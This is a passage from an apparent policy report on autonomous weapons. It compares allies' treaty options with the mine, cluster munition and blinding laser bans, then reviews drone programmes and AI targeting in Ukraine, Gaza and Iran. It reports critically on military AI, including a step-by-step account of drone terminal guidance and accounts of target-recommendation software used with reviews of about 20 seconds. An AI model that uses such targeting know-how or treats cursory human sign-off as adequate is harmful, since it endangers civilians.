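If Bessent described it accurately, the promise covers the two countries with the most advanced AI, neither of which endorsed the 2026 REAIM text. It might also apply to software that recommends targets, which a treaty limited to weapons could miss. But the promise as Bessent reported it would allow a commander to launch a drone to search for tanks, or an officer to approve 50 targets in a minute, because both are "involved" in the attack. It requires less than meaningful human control and arguably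 less than the American standard, which at least requires the human judgment to be "appropriate".

A firmer version could resemble the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its written account of the meeting. The commitment was not binding and nobody could verify it, but other countries could quote it to either government, and a written account is much harder to revise or deny than an official's recollection of a private conversation.

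The talks suggest that Washington objects less to human involvement than to a treaty that would define and enforce it. Allies who want clearer rules could ask the United States to put Bessent's promise in writing, which would test its commitment without requiring a treaty.

### Could willing democracies make a treaty without the rest?

States can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly could start negotiations, or a group of governments could hold its own, as happened in the Oslo Process, which produced the ban on cluster munitions. No single state could then block the text. Rauf told Deen that the most committed governments are increasingly prepared to leave if the CCW remains stuck, but he thinks the choice depends on what the experts achieve by 2028 and on the supporters' political will.

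The number of willing states is hard to predict. Some of the 98 may want binding rules only if Russia has to obey them too. They can support a protocol within the CCW knowing that it will need Russian consent, but a treaty made outside it might restrict their own forces and leave Russia's free. Austria and Ireland, which belong to no military alliance, may accept this, but Poland and Estonia probably would not.

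NATO members would also have to decide what they could do alongside American forces. Suppose Belgium joined a treaty that banned drones from targeting people, the United States stayed out, and a Belgian sensor located enemy soldiers for an American drone. If the strike complied with IHL, the United States would not have broken any rule that binds it, so Belgium would not be liable for assisting an unlawful act. Belgium would break the law only if the treaty itself forbade its members to help.

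If the drafters included that prohibition, Belgium would have to withhold its data from such strikes. This would give the treaty some influence over American operations but discourage NATO members from joining. Without it, more allies might sign, but Belgian sensors could still be used to find people for a weapon that Belgium had banned for itself.

Governments that want a treaty can put off choosing a forum. They could work through the CCW until 2028 while preparing a text that they would be willing to adopt without Russia or the United States. If that threat were credible, it might help the CCW talks, because opponents who vetoed a text there would risk a stricter treaty written without them. But Russia and the United States could decide that a treaty they never intend to join is no threat.

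## What did earlier weapons agreements among allies achieve?

Most NATO members joined the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not. All three did join a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. The mine and cluster munition bans show what a rule can do when many allies accept it but the strongest one refuses, and the laser ban shows what it took to get the great powers to agree as well.

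### A mine ban without the United States

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. In 1996 the members of the CCW tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban them, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. Countries that join the treaty may not use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

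Members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). The report lists 51 countries that have produced these mines, but only 12 were still listed as producers in 2025, all of them outside the treaty. Of those 12, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing new mines. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States never joined the treaty but had stopped production. Legal exports had almost ceased by the late 1990s, and the remaining trade was small and mostly secret.

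Casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell and then rose. The campaign's researchers counted about 25 a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. In 2025 they counted 6,929, or 19 a day, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half of those were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

The casualty total is only a rough measure of what the treaty achieved, because it includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, while improvised mines caused 2,077. The treaty also bans improvised mines, but armed groups make and lay many of them, and only states can join the treaty.

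For a long time the United States behaved almost like a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, made no new ones, and used them only once in the treaty's first quarter-century, in Afghanistan in 2002, as Abramson reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Its written policy was less steady. Barack Obama confined the mines to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Trump lifted that limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and Hegseth lifted it again on 2 December 2025. In 2020 the White House argued that the restrictions could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Hegseth called the mines a "force multiplier" in a Pentagon memo, according to a Washington Post story carried in the Daily Herald, *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. The memo still rules out mines that lack self-destruction and self-deactivation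 features. The treaty bans antipersonnel mines with or without those features.

It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed to American restraint. The export ban came five years before it, and American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan spent much of their time patrolling roads, where their own mines would have endangered them. But Just Security reported that American officials said in 2014 they were looking for a way to join eventually. Obama's and Biden's policies both followed the treaty closely everywhere except Korea, and it is difficult to see why either president would have chosen those particular limits without it.

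The United States abandoned its restraint when a partner was at war. In November and December 2024, President Biden announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to the policy he had adopted two years earlier. Ukraine was a member of the treaty banning such mines and could not lawfully accept them.

A non-member can also switch to a weapon that the treaty doesn't cover. During the war with Iran in March 2026, images appeared of objects that three weapons experts identified as American air-dropped anti-vehicle mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and the US military declined to comment. The treaty would not have prohibited these mines even if the United States had joined, because it covers only mines that a person sets off. A Human Rights Watch adviser warned CBS that other kinds of vehicles might also set them off.

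### Five allies leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced two weeks later that it would leave as well, although its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining in 2012. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

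Some of these countries' armed forces had recently advised that they did not need the mines. The Finnish Defence Forces said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems". That December his Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that Estonia could defend itself without leaving the treaty.

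Supporters of the withdrawals could cite the dense Russian minefields that helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, but the Latvian and Estonian assessments came after that. The ministers may have weighed the evidence differently, or wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use every available weapon. Fear of Russia does not fully explain the decision, since Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty and expressed concern about the departures.

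The treaty did slow the five governments down, because parliaments had to vote and each country then had to wait six months. Even the Baltic states took nine months from the ministers' recommendation to withdrawal. The US government, by contrast, changed its policy with a memo. The other members could do little except complain. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start making the mines.

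Ukraine could not leave in this way, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the country is at war. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. The drafters had anticipated that a country under attack would want to use mines again, but they had no way to make it keep its promise.

The treaty still has 162 members because the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined. None of the three has an army that could replace Poland's or Finland's, so the membership total understates the loss.

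### Fighting beside a country that uses cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer these weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so.

On its own, that last rule might have kept a British battalion from fighting beside American artillery. Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and other American allies therefore pressed for Article 21, which allows members to take part in military operations with a non-member that might use cluster munitions. In return, members must tell non-members about their own obligations and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using the weapons.

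Article 21 also sets limits. A member may not use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions itself, and may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition. Suppose a British officer under fire calls an American battery for help:

| What the British side does | Position under the convention |
|---|---|
| Fights in a coalition whose American units carry cluster shells | Allowed |
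| Asks the battery to hit an enemy position and leaves the choice of shell to the Americans | Probably allowed |
| Asks for cluster shells by name when the choice is Britain's alone | Forbidden |
| Lets the Americans store the shells in Britain or move them through it | Disputed |
| Fires the shells itself | Forbidden |

Human Rights Watch and many members think storage and transit count as forbidden assistance. Australia's law allows non-members' forces to do both. The compromise made it easier for American allies to join but left them free to benefit from a weapon they had given up.

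Drafters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy Article 21, which would answer part of the earlier question about a Belgian sensor that finds soldiers for an American drone. But the article's wording fits cases where an officer asks for a weapon and somebody chooses one. In a network that connects sensors to weapons automatically, the software may match the target to the drone. Belgium would then never "expressly request" the drone, so a copy of Article 21 would restrain Belgium very little unless the drafters also covered the supply of targeting data.

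### Shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send Ukraine cluster shells because ordinary artillery shells were running short, and further deliveries followed. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and neither had Russia. Russia had used cluster munitions extensively since its invasion, and Ukraine had also used them.

The allies offered only mild discouragement. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that his country discouraged the use of such weapons. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who had signed the convention for Germany as foreign minister, said that Germany could not block the United States in that situation. German journalists later reported that some of the shells had come from an American depot at Miesau, in western Germany. This raised the disputed question of storage and transit, but the German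 government did not stop the deliveries.

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had more influence in peacetime over American weapons stored on their territory. Around 2010, after Britain and Norway had joined the convention, the United States removed the cluster munitions it kept in both countries. The stocks were easy to move elsewhere, and nobody urgently needed them. By contrast, when the United States sent cluster shells from Germany in 2023, it was helping Ukraine, which Germany was also arming.

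The ban has also affected what Americans say and buy. The United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026). Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016 after export approvals became politically difficult to obtain. In March 2026 the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, condemned Iran for firing an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition" at Israel. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that his words match the convention and contradict American policy. Cooper used the stigma to criticize an enemy while the Pentagon was already reinvesting in the weapons.

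On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its government argued that it should not deny itself weapons that Russia was using, although Lithuania had never owned any. Twelve days later, its defence minister joined the call to leave the mine treaty. Governments considering withdrawal from that treaty could see that Lithuania had faced no serious consequences for leaving the first, though the timing does not prove that one departure led to the others.

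The convention's members held their third review conference in September 2026 in Laos, where unexploded American bomblets from the 1960s and 1970s still kill people. They were due to adopt a review of progress, a plan for the following years and a political declaration, according to *Laos Finalises Preparations for 3rd Review Conference of Convention on Cluster Munitions*, by the Lao state news agency KPL. Vanuatu had become the 112th member in March, according to the convention's announcement, *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM*. That returned membership to its level before Lithuania left.

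### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

In the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a long distance. Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC campaigned for a ban. The United States resisted at first but changed its position in September 1995, and the CCW adopted its protocol on blinding lasers the following month. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, at about the same time. China had recently offered a blinding laser for sale, but it joined the protocol too.

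A cancelled programme is strong evidence that a rule has stopped development, and few weapons treaties have such a clear example. There have since been scattered reports of lasers injuring pilots' eyes, but no army is known to have routinely used them to blind its enemies.

The timing of the ban helped, because no army relied on blinding lasers yet. There were no large stocks to destroy, no factories to close and few officers whose careers depended on them. Every government could also imagine its own soldiers coming home blind. Major rivals joined, so none of them had to give up the weapon alone. But these frightening weapons may also have had limited military use. Smoke and protective goggles can defeat them, and an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually use a gun instead. A ban is easier to keep when armies don't much want the weapon, so the law may deserve less credit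 for the good record than it seems to.

Supporters also gave up a lot to get the agreement. Sweden and the ICRC had wanted to ban deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever laser a soldier used. The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, whether or not they have other combat functions. It defines permanent blindness as an incurable, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. Unenhanced vision means the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses, so a laser designed only to blind soldiers looking through binoculars would fall outside the ban. Armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, as well as lasers that temporarily dazzle people or attack sensors. The protocol also exempts blinding as a side effect of lawful use, and it has no inspectors.

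A comparable agreement on autonomous weapons would ban something narrow that the United States, Russia and China have little interest in doing. The obvious candidate is letting software launch nuclear weapons. Such a ban would be worthwhile, but it would not restrict the drones used in Ukraine.

### Do such treaties change countries that never join?

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower compared the mine treaty with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. He traced what governments said and did after the treaties took effect, including governments that did not join. He concluded that a treaty can change the expectations that even powerful non-members face, and that the United States moved much of the way towards the mine ban without joining. This method can show officials responding to a treaty, but not exactly how they would have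 behaved without it. The book also predates the transfers to Ukraine and the withdrawals.

Statistical studies are less encouraging, though none tests exactly the same thing. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow compared how well the two sides in twentieth-century wars between states obeyed various rules, including those on chemical weapons and prisoners. Each side's conduct tended to follow its enemy's, and this pattern was stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This suggests that a coalition may comply less reliably if its likely enemy has not joined the treaty. But the study compares countries at war with each other, so it provides little evidence about how a non-member behaves towards its own allies, and most of the wars predate the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

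Steven Hoffman and colleagues pooled 224 studies of treaties of all kinds in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended. In other areas, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to improve results, and the mine and cluster munition treaties have very weak enforcement. However, the pooled results cover many subjects and depend on which treaties researchers chose to study, so they cannot show whether the mine ban changed American behaviour.

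Countries also choose which treaties to join, and those that signed the mine ban may have been the ones that needed mines least. If so, anyone who simply compared members with non-members would mistake an existing difference for an effect of the treaty. The four non-members that stopped production are helpful here because they had no legal duty to stop. They may have stopped because they had enough mines in storage, because demand had collapsed or because the stigma had begun to harm them, and the last two reasons could both be indirect effects of the treaty.

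This evidence suggests that a rule accepted by only some allies can influence the others when they don't need the weapon and want something from the allies that accepted it, such as a place to store weapons or a market for them. The rule has much less influence once a war makes the weapon seem necessary.

### How autonomous weapons compare

| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
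|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Moderate, mainly for defenders | High against troops and vehicles spread over an area | Low, with legal alternatives | High in some roles and probably rising |
| Visibility | Mined fields and amputees remain for decades | Unexploded bomblets can be collected and identified | Doctors can recognise the injuries | Wreckage may not show whether a person chose the target |
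| Definition | A person sets it off | Based largely on the number and weight of the bomblets | Based on what the designers intended | Depends on software and how people use it |
| When an ally feels threatened | Five left and Ukraine declared a suspension | Lithuania left and the United States supplied Ukraine | No comparable test | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine abstained in the 2024 UN vote |

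The comparison with mines is most discouraging on military value. The commanders who thought they could do without mines expected to use better weapons instead, and autonomous drones may be among those weapons. Of the five allies that left the mine treaty, all except Finland also declined to endorse the 2026 REAIM text, even though it was not binding. A treaty requiring the same governments to give up drones would probably need either Russian participation or an exception for national defence, which could be broad enough to cover almost any use they intended.

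The earlier campaigns against mines and cluster munitions were possible because the evidence was visible. Journalists could photograph a child who had stepped on a mine, and a deminer could read the markings on a bomblet. If a drone kills a child, campaigners would need the drone's records to show whether an operator approved the attack, and the army that launched it normally controls those records.

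The mine treaty offers a more hopeful lesson about definitions. It defines a banned mine by what sets it off, not by how sophisticated it is. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines notes that in 2015 the designers of a Russian mine, the POM-3, claimed its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. The treaty would ban that mine anyway, because a person triggers it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses much the same logic. Diplomats could apply it without first agreeing how much human judgment is enough, but it would not cover a drone that targets tanks.

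### Where the comparison breaks down

A mine is a separate object that a government can count and destroy. Finland and Poland must acquire new mines before they can lay any, which gives their neighbours and critics some warning. A country that had promised to keep its drones under human control might need only a software update to make them autonomous. Six months' notice is therefore a weaker safeguard for autonomous weapons, because an army could finish its preparations in that time or break the promise in secret.

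The main humanitarian objection to mines and cluster munitions was also different, because these weapons keep killing people after a war ends, when they no longer help anyone win it. An autonomous drone usually explodes, crashes or returns within hours. Even if better software makes attacks more accurate, as some argue it will, it would not protect a farmer who finds an unexploded bomblet 30 years later. Objections to autonomous weapons are more about mistakes during an attack, responsibility, and how easily a few people could use many of these weapons.

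The cluster convention even gave allies a reason to buy weapons with more autonomy. Its definition of cluster munitions excludes munitions with fewer than ten explosive submunitions, if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell meets these conditions. It releases two submunitions, each of which searches the ground with its own sensors and fires at a vehicle it detects. The negotiators accepted such weapons because they leave far fewer unexploded bombs behind. A member may therefore attack tanks spread across a field with a shell that finds its own targets, but not with an older one that scatters bomblets over them.

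## What have democracies built and used since making these promises?

Unlike the mine treaty, NATO's AI principles and the Political Declaration do not ban any weapon, so a country could buy any number of drones without breaking its promises. Judging whether the allies have kept these promises requires looking at how they test their systems, who decides on each attack and whether lawyers have ever delayed a programme.

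### From Replicator to a drone command

In August 2023, between the first and final versions of the Political Declaration, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years to help deter China. All of them would be cheap enough to lose in battle. *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of the project by Hicks and Sherman, a former speechwriter, cites a former official who said that "hundreds" of systems had arrived by June 2025, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman can't say whether the Pentagon met its August deadline. The Washington Times (2025) also reported that the programme seemed to have fielded only hundreds, although the exact number is classified.

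The reported reasons for the shortfall are technical and financial, and none is a legal objection. Responsible Statecraft's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation lists systems that were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to manufacture, and some that existed only as concepts when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command many different drones at once. These problems are somewhat relevant to NATO's principle of reliability, but commanders would reject a faulty drone even without that principle.

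The first Replicator weapon the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, whose early version did not need the senior review in Directive 3000.09. Hicks kept many of the other names secret to keep information from China, so outsiders can't tell how many of the weapons needed that review or whether any failed it.

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. The sums have since grown enormously.

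| Programme | Money | Published numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator's first phase, 2023–2025 | About $1 billion over two years | "Hundreds" delivered by June 2025 |
| Army purchase of small drones, announced December 2025 | $1 billion | About 340,000 planned over two years |
| Deliveries to US forces in the Middle East, 2026 | About $782 million | More than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 uncrewed vessels and 24,000 counter-drone systems |
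| DAWG, request for fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion | None |

The Army figures come from *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026), and the Middle East delivery figures come from a Pentagon release reproduced in *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (Newsroom America, 2026). Orders have been smaller than the plans. A Pentagon official told ExecutiveGov that the department's drone programme had ordered 30,000 drones and would order 60,000 more in September.

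DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, so the new request is more than 240 times as large. But most of that request depends on reconciliation, a special budget procedure that Congress may not use (Breaking Defense, 2026). The ordinary defence bill includes $1 billion for the group, according to a House Appropriations Committee summary.

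These budgets are better evidence of demand for drones than for autonomous weapons. Oliverio's breakdown of a closely related $53.6 billion request includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, many of which will have a human pilot on the ground, and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", which helps machines work together. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. It also reads the directive as not currently authorising one. The Pentagon has not confirmed this directly. The directive would permit such a weapon after senior review, so the absence of reports is better evidence than the directive that none has been deployed.

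The new Autonomous Warfare Command could change who makes these decisions. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, promising to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission has been approved, according to a memo of 30 November, and it is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. In the wording Vincent quotes, the command will work with industry to build affordable uncrewed systems quickly, adapt them and "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange", which means the enemy should have to spend more to stop a drone than the Pentagon spent to buy it.

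The mission does not mention human judgment or the law, but the directive still applies, as it does to every part of the department. The bigger concern is that the same organisation may decide it wants a weapon, buy it and use it, which leaves fewer outsiders to object. Congress could attach conditions when it creates the command. But according to the memo, without new legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the work could go ahead anyway.

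### Weapons that shoot at drones

Counter-drone systems make up about 95% of this year's deliveries to the Middle East. They also face the lightest requirements under the directive, since jammers and supervised base defences that target only equipment need no senior review. The exemption makes sense, because shooting down a drone kills nobody unless the wreckage or a stray round hits someone.

Hegseth wants to speed up the use of these systems further. His memo of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Legal reviews continue, and components must send them to the Pentagon's general counsel. The corrected memo dropped a sentence about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a fielding review, but this may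 only reflect a change of office, since other references to the same lawyer were also removed. The new rule on delays is more significant because superiors may hold a recorded refusal against the official who made it, and the reported parts of the memo mention no similar record for approving a request too soon.

The counter-drone label can also cover strike weapons. The Pentagon awarded Perennial Autonomy a counter-drone contract worth up to $500 million. It includes interceptors and the Hornet, a "midrange strike drone" that American forces already use in the Middle East. A strike drone doesn't qualify for the base-defence exemption just because a counter-drone office bought it. If officials applied the exemption anyway, they would change the drone's legal category without reducing the risk.

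Perennial Autonomy belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who also chaired the NSCAI. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls it one of the key companies in Ukraine's adoption of AI. Use on the Ukrainian front is helpful evidence that a drone works, but an American reviewer would still need to know how it behaves around Middle Eastern traffic, where a pickup truck may carry fighters or civilian goods.

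### How a Ukrainian drone attacks after losing its link

Ukraine isn't in NATO, but it endorsed the Pathways to Action and depends on the allies for much of its equipment. Jamming is intense at the front, and hills or buildings can block a drone's radio signal just as it descends. *Terminal guidance* lets it finish the attack anyway:

1. The pilot watches the drone's video, finds a target and places a box around it on the screen.
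2. The software stores the appearance of whatever is inside the box. In each new video frame it searches near the last position for the closest match.
3. It measures how far the match has drifted from where it should be in the picture, and steers to correct the difference.
4. When the radio link fails, the drone keeps doing this with its own camera and computer. The pilot can no longer see the target or call off the attack.
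5. If smoke or a tree hides the target, the drone may fly on, crash, or search for something similar.

Under the American definitions this is usually a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. But a drone that loses one truck in the last step and finds another has arguably selected a target itself, even if the pilot never instructed it to.

If the link fails when a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is 500 metres from a truck, the drone will arrive 18 seconds later. If a bus stops beside the truck in that time, nobody can intervene. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell either, and a long-range shell may be in the air for longer, so this doesn't by itself make the drone unlawful. The pilot has also usually had a closer look at the target than a gunner would. Both Ukraine and Russia also have drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control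 until impact despite jamming. These drones are slower and have a limited range, but they mean that jamming does not always force an army to let software control the final seconds of flight.

Ukraine went a little further in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 strike on Russian airfields. According to Just Security, operators chose groups of targets on their screens, but drones that lost their signal could adjust their course, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on their own. The software could therefore choose which aircraft to hit from a group the operators had selected.

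There is no official count of drones with terminal guidance. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, paid for by the Pentagon. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted attack drones that year, so the kits would have equipped less than 1% of them. Other companies sell similar modules, so the real share was higher and has probably grown since. *Found It, Hit It*, Martyshchenko's Ukrainian report for Radio Svoboda, quotes an enthusiastic account of software that spots a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot may have seen it. UNN's *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) cautions that AI cannot yet replace the operator entirely.

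Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised drones' hit rate from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven ordinary drones for each hit, but only one or two guided ones. These estimates come from people close to the industry, not from a controlled trial. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* gives a hit rate of up to 95% for interceptors, which chase other drones across a mostly empty sky.

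A hit rate also doesn't separate harmless misses from the mistakes that matter most in law. If 75 out of 100 drones hit their targets, the other 25 may have fallen in a field or struck a passing car. No public figures show how often the software switches to the wrong object. Ukraine's ministry may have the test results that NATO's principle of reliability calls for, but outsiders have only the success rates.

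### "Everything it sees will be killed"

In one reported attack in Ukraine, no human chose the targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years ago ten quadcopters flew to Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, and one truck". UNITED24 Media, which has Ukrainian state backing, calls this account the only evidence that a weapon of this kind has killed soldiers. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry, and nobody has published the drones' records.

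If it happened as he describes, its legality would depend on details he doesn't give. The unit may have known that only Russian troops were in the area. Even so, a drone that attacks every person it sees would presumably attack a wounded or surrendering soldier.

According to the same article, the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. These could both be true if the rules cover only particular systems. The attack came well before the Pathways, so it could not have breached them. However, Ukraine has a treaty duty under Article 36 to review new weapons, and it would be useful to know whether anyone reviewed these drones before they flew.

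### Germany and Poland buy strike drones

ICDS describes the adoption of military AI across European NATO countries as uneven. Germany is among those now spending heavily on it. In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved initial orders worth roughly €540 million for two types of loitering munition, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, mainly for the German brigade in Lithuania. The government has not published the contracts, so the best descriptions of the human role in using these weapons come from its general policy and from the companies.

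German policy leaves decisions over life and death to humans. Helsing says that its HX-2 drone can search for, re-identify and engage a target without a data connection, and that a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. With a person in the loop, a soldier chooses a tank and the drone finds that tank again after jamming cuts the link, which fits German policy. With a person only on the loop, the drone could choose the tank while a soldier watched, and the soldier could no longer monitor it once the link failed. That would be hard to reconcile with the policy, so whether the HX-2 complies depends largely on which mode the army allows.

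Lawmakers limited follow-on orders, and much of the public debate was about the investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Stark's Virtus drone missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. The known disputes were about cost, ownership and whether the drones worked, not legal review.

Poland agreed in May 2025 to buy almost 10,000 Warmate munitions from WB Group, a Polish company. According to the manufacturer, an operator picks the target on a video screen and the munition can track it during the final approach. This gives a human a clear role and makes the Warmate more like the early Switchblade than a drone that searches for tanks. Poland has been one of the allies most reluctant to accept international limits on autonomous weapons, yet the Warmate would meet a stricter standard than Poland has been willing to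 support.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

People worry that these drones will make the final decision themselves. Decision-support software leaves the decision to a person, but the problem is that the person adds very little to it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators feel pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority.

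The most detailed evidence comes from Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said before the war that such a system produced 100 targets a day, where the army had previously produced 50 a year. In April 2024 the same publications reported on Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to be a militant. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as likely militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of the names was wrong.

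At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. We can't work out from these figures how many of the people on the list Israel attacked.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful. The military and the officers agree that people made the final decisions but disagree about whether those people did any real checking, and the army holds the records that could settle this. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supported part of the officers' story, finding that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 officers could risk up to 20 civilian deaths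 in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had kept to the law.

Israel did not join the REAIM Blueprint, but it still has a duty under customary international law to take feasible precautions. If the officers are right, a 20-second check of a person's sex looks very hard to defend, at least for junior suspects whom the army had time to investigate. It would also fall well short of the Pathways' later advice that such systems should support human judgement without replacing it.

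There is no public sign that Israel withdrew either system for legal reasons. In September 2025 one supplier, Microsoft, disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The decision did not concern Lavender, and none of the allies' shared principles required it.

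### A thousand targets in Iran

American forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. US Central Command said they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported in March that planners were using Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, to suggest targets, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance. Just Security treats the war as an example of AI advising on or automating steps before and after anyone fires a weapon.

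Admiral Cooper, the American commander, said that month that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to strike. That fits the Political Declaration's call for appropriate care, but he didn't say how long anyone spent on a target, and officials haven't published a figure.

The pace of the bombing doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which sounds as hurried as the targeting in Gaza, but if 20 teams shared the work, each would have had almost half an hour per target. Planners had also probably prepared many of the strikes months earlier. The legal question is how much time people spent on the targets that the software had proposed or moved up the list, and those may have been a minority.

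On the first day, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said that more than 150 people died, many of them children. According to the New York Times, a preliminary American inquiry found that US forces had hit the school because outdated information still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. The reports did not establish whether AI had any role. Outdated information can mislead a human analyst just as easily, but software that ranks 1,000 targets in seconds can spread an error faster than people can catch it.

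Under NATO's principle of traceability, investigators should be able to find out which source supplied the building's details, whether Maven passed them on, and who looked at a recent image before approving the strike. NSPM-11, signed three months later, omitted that principle, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover targeting software.

### What secrecy hides

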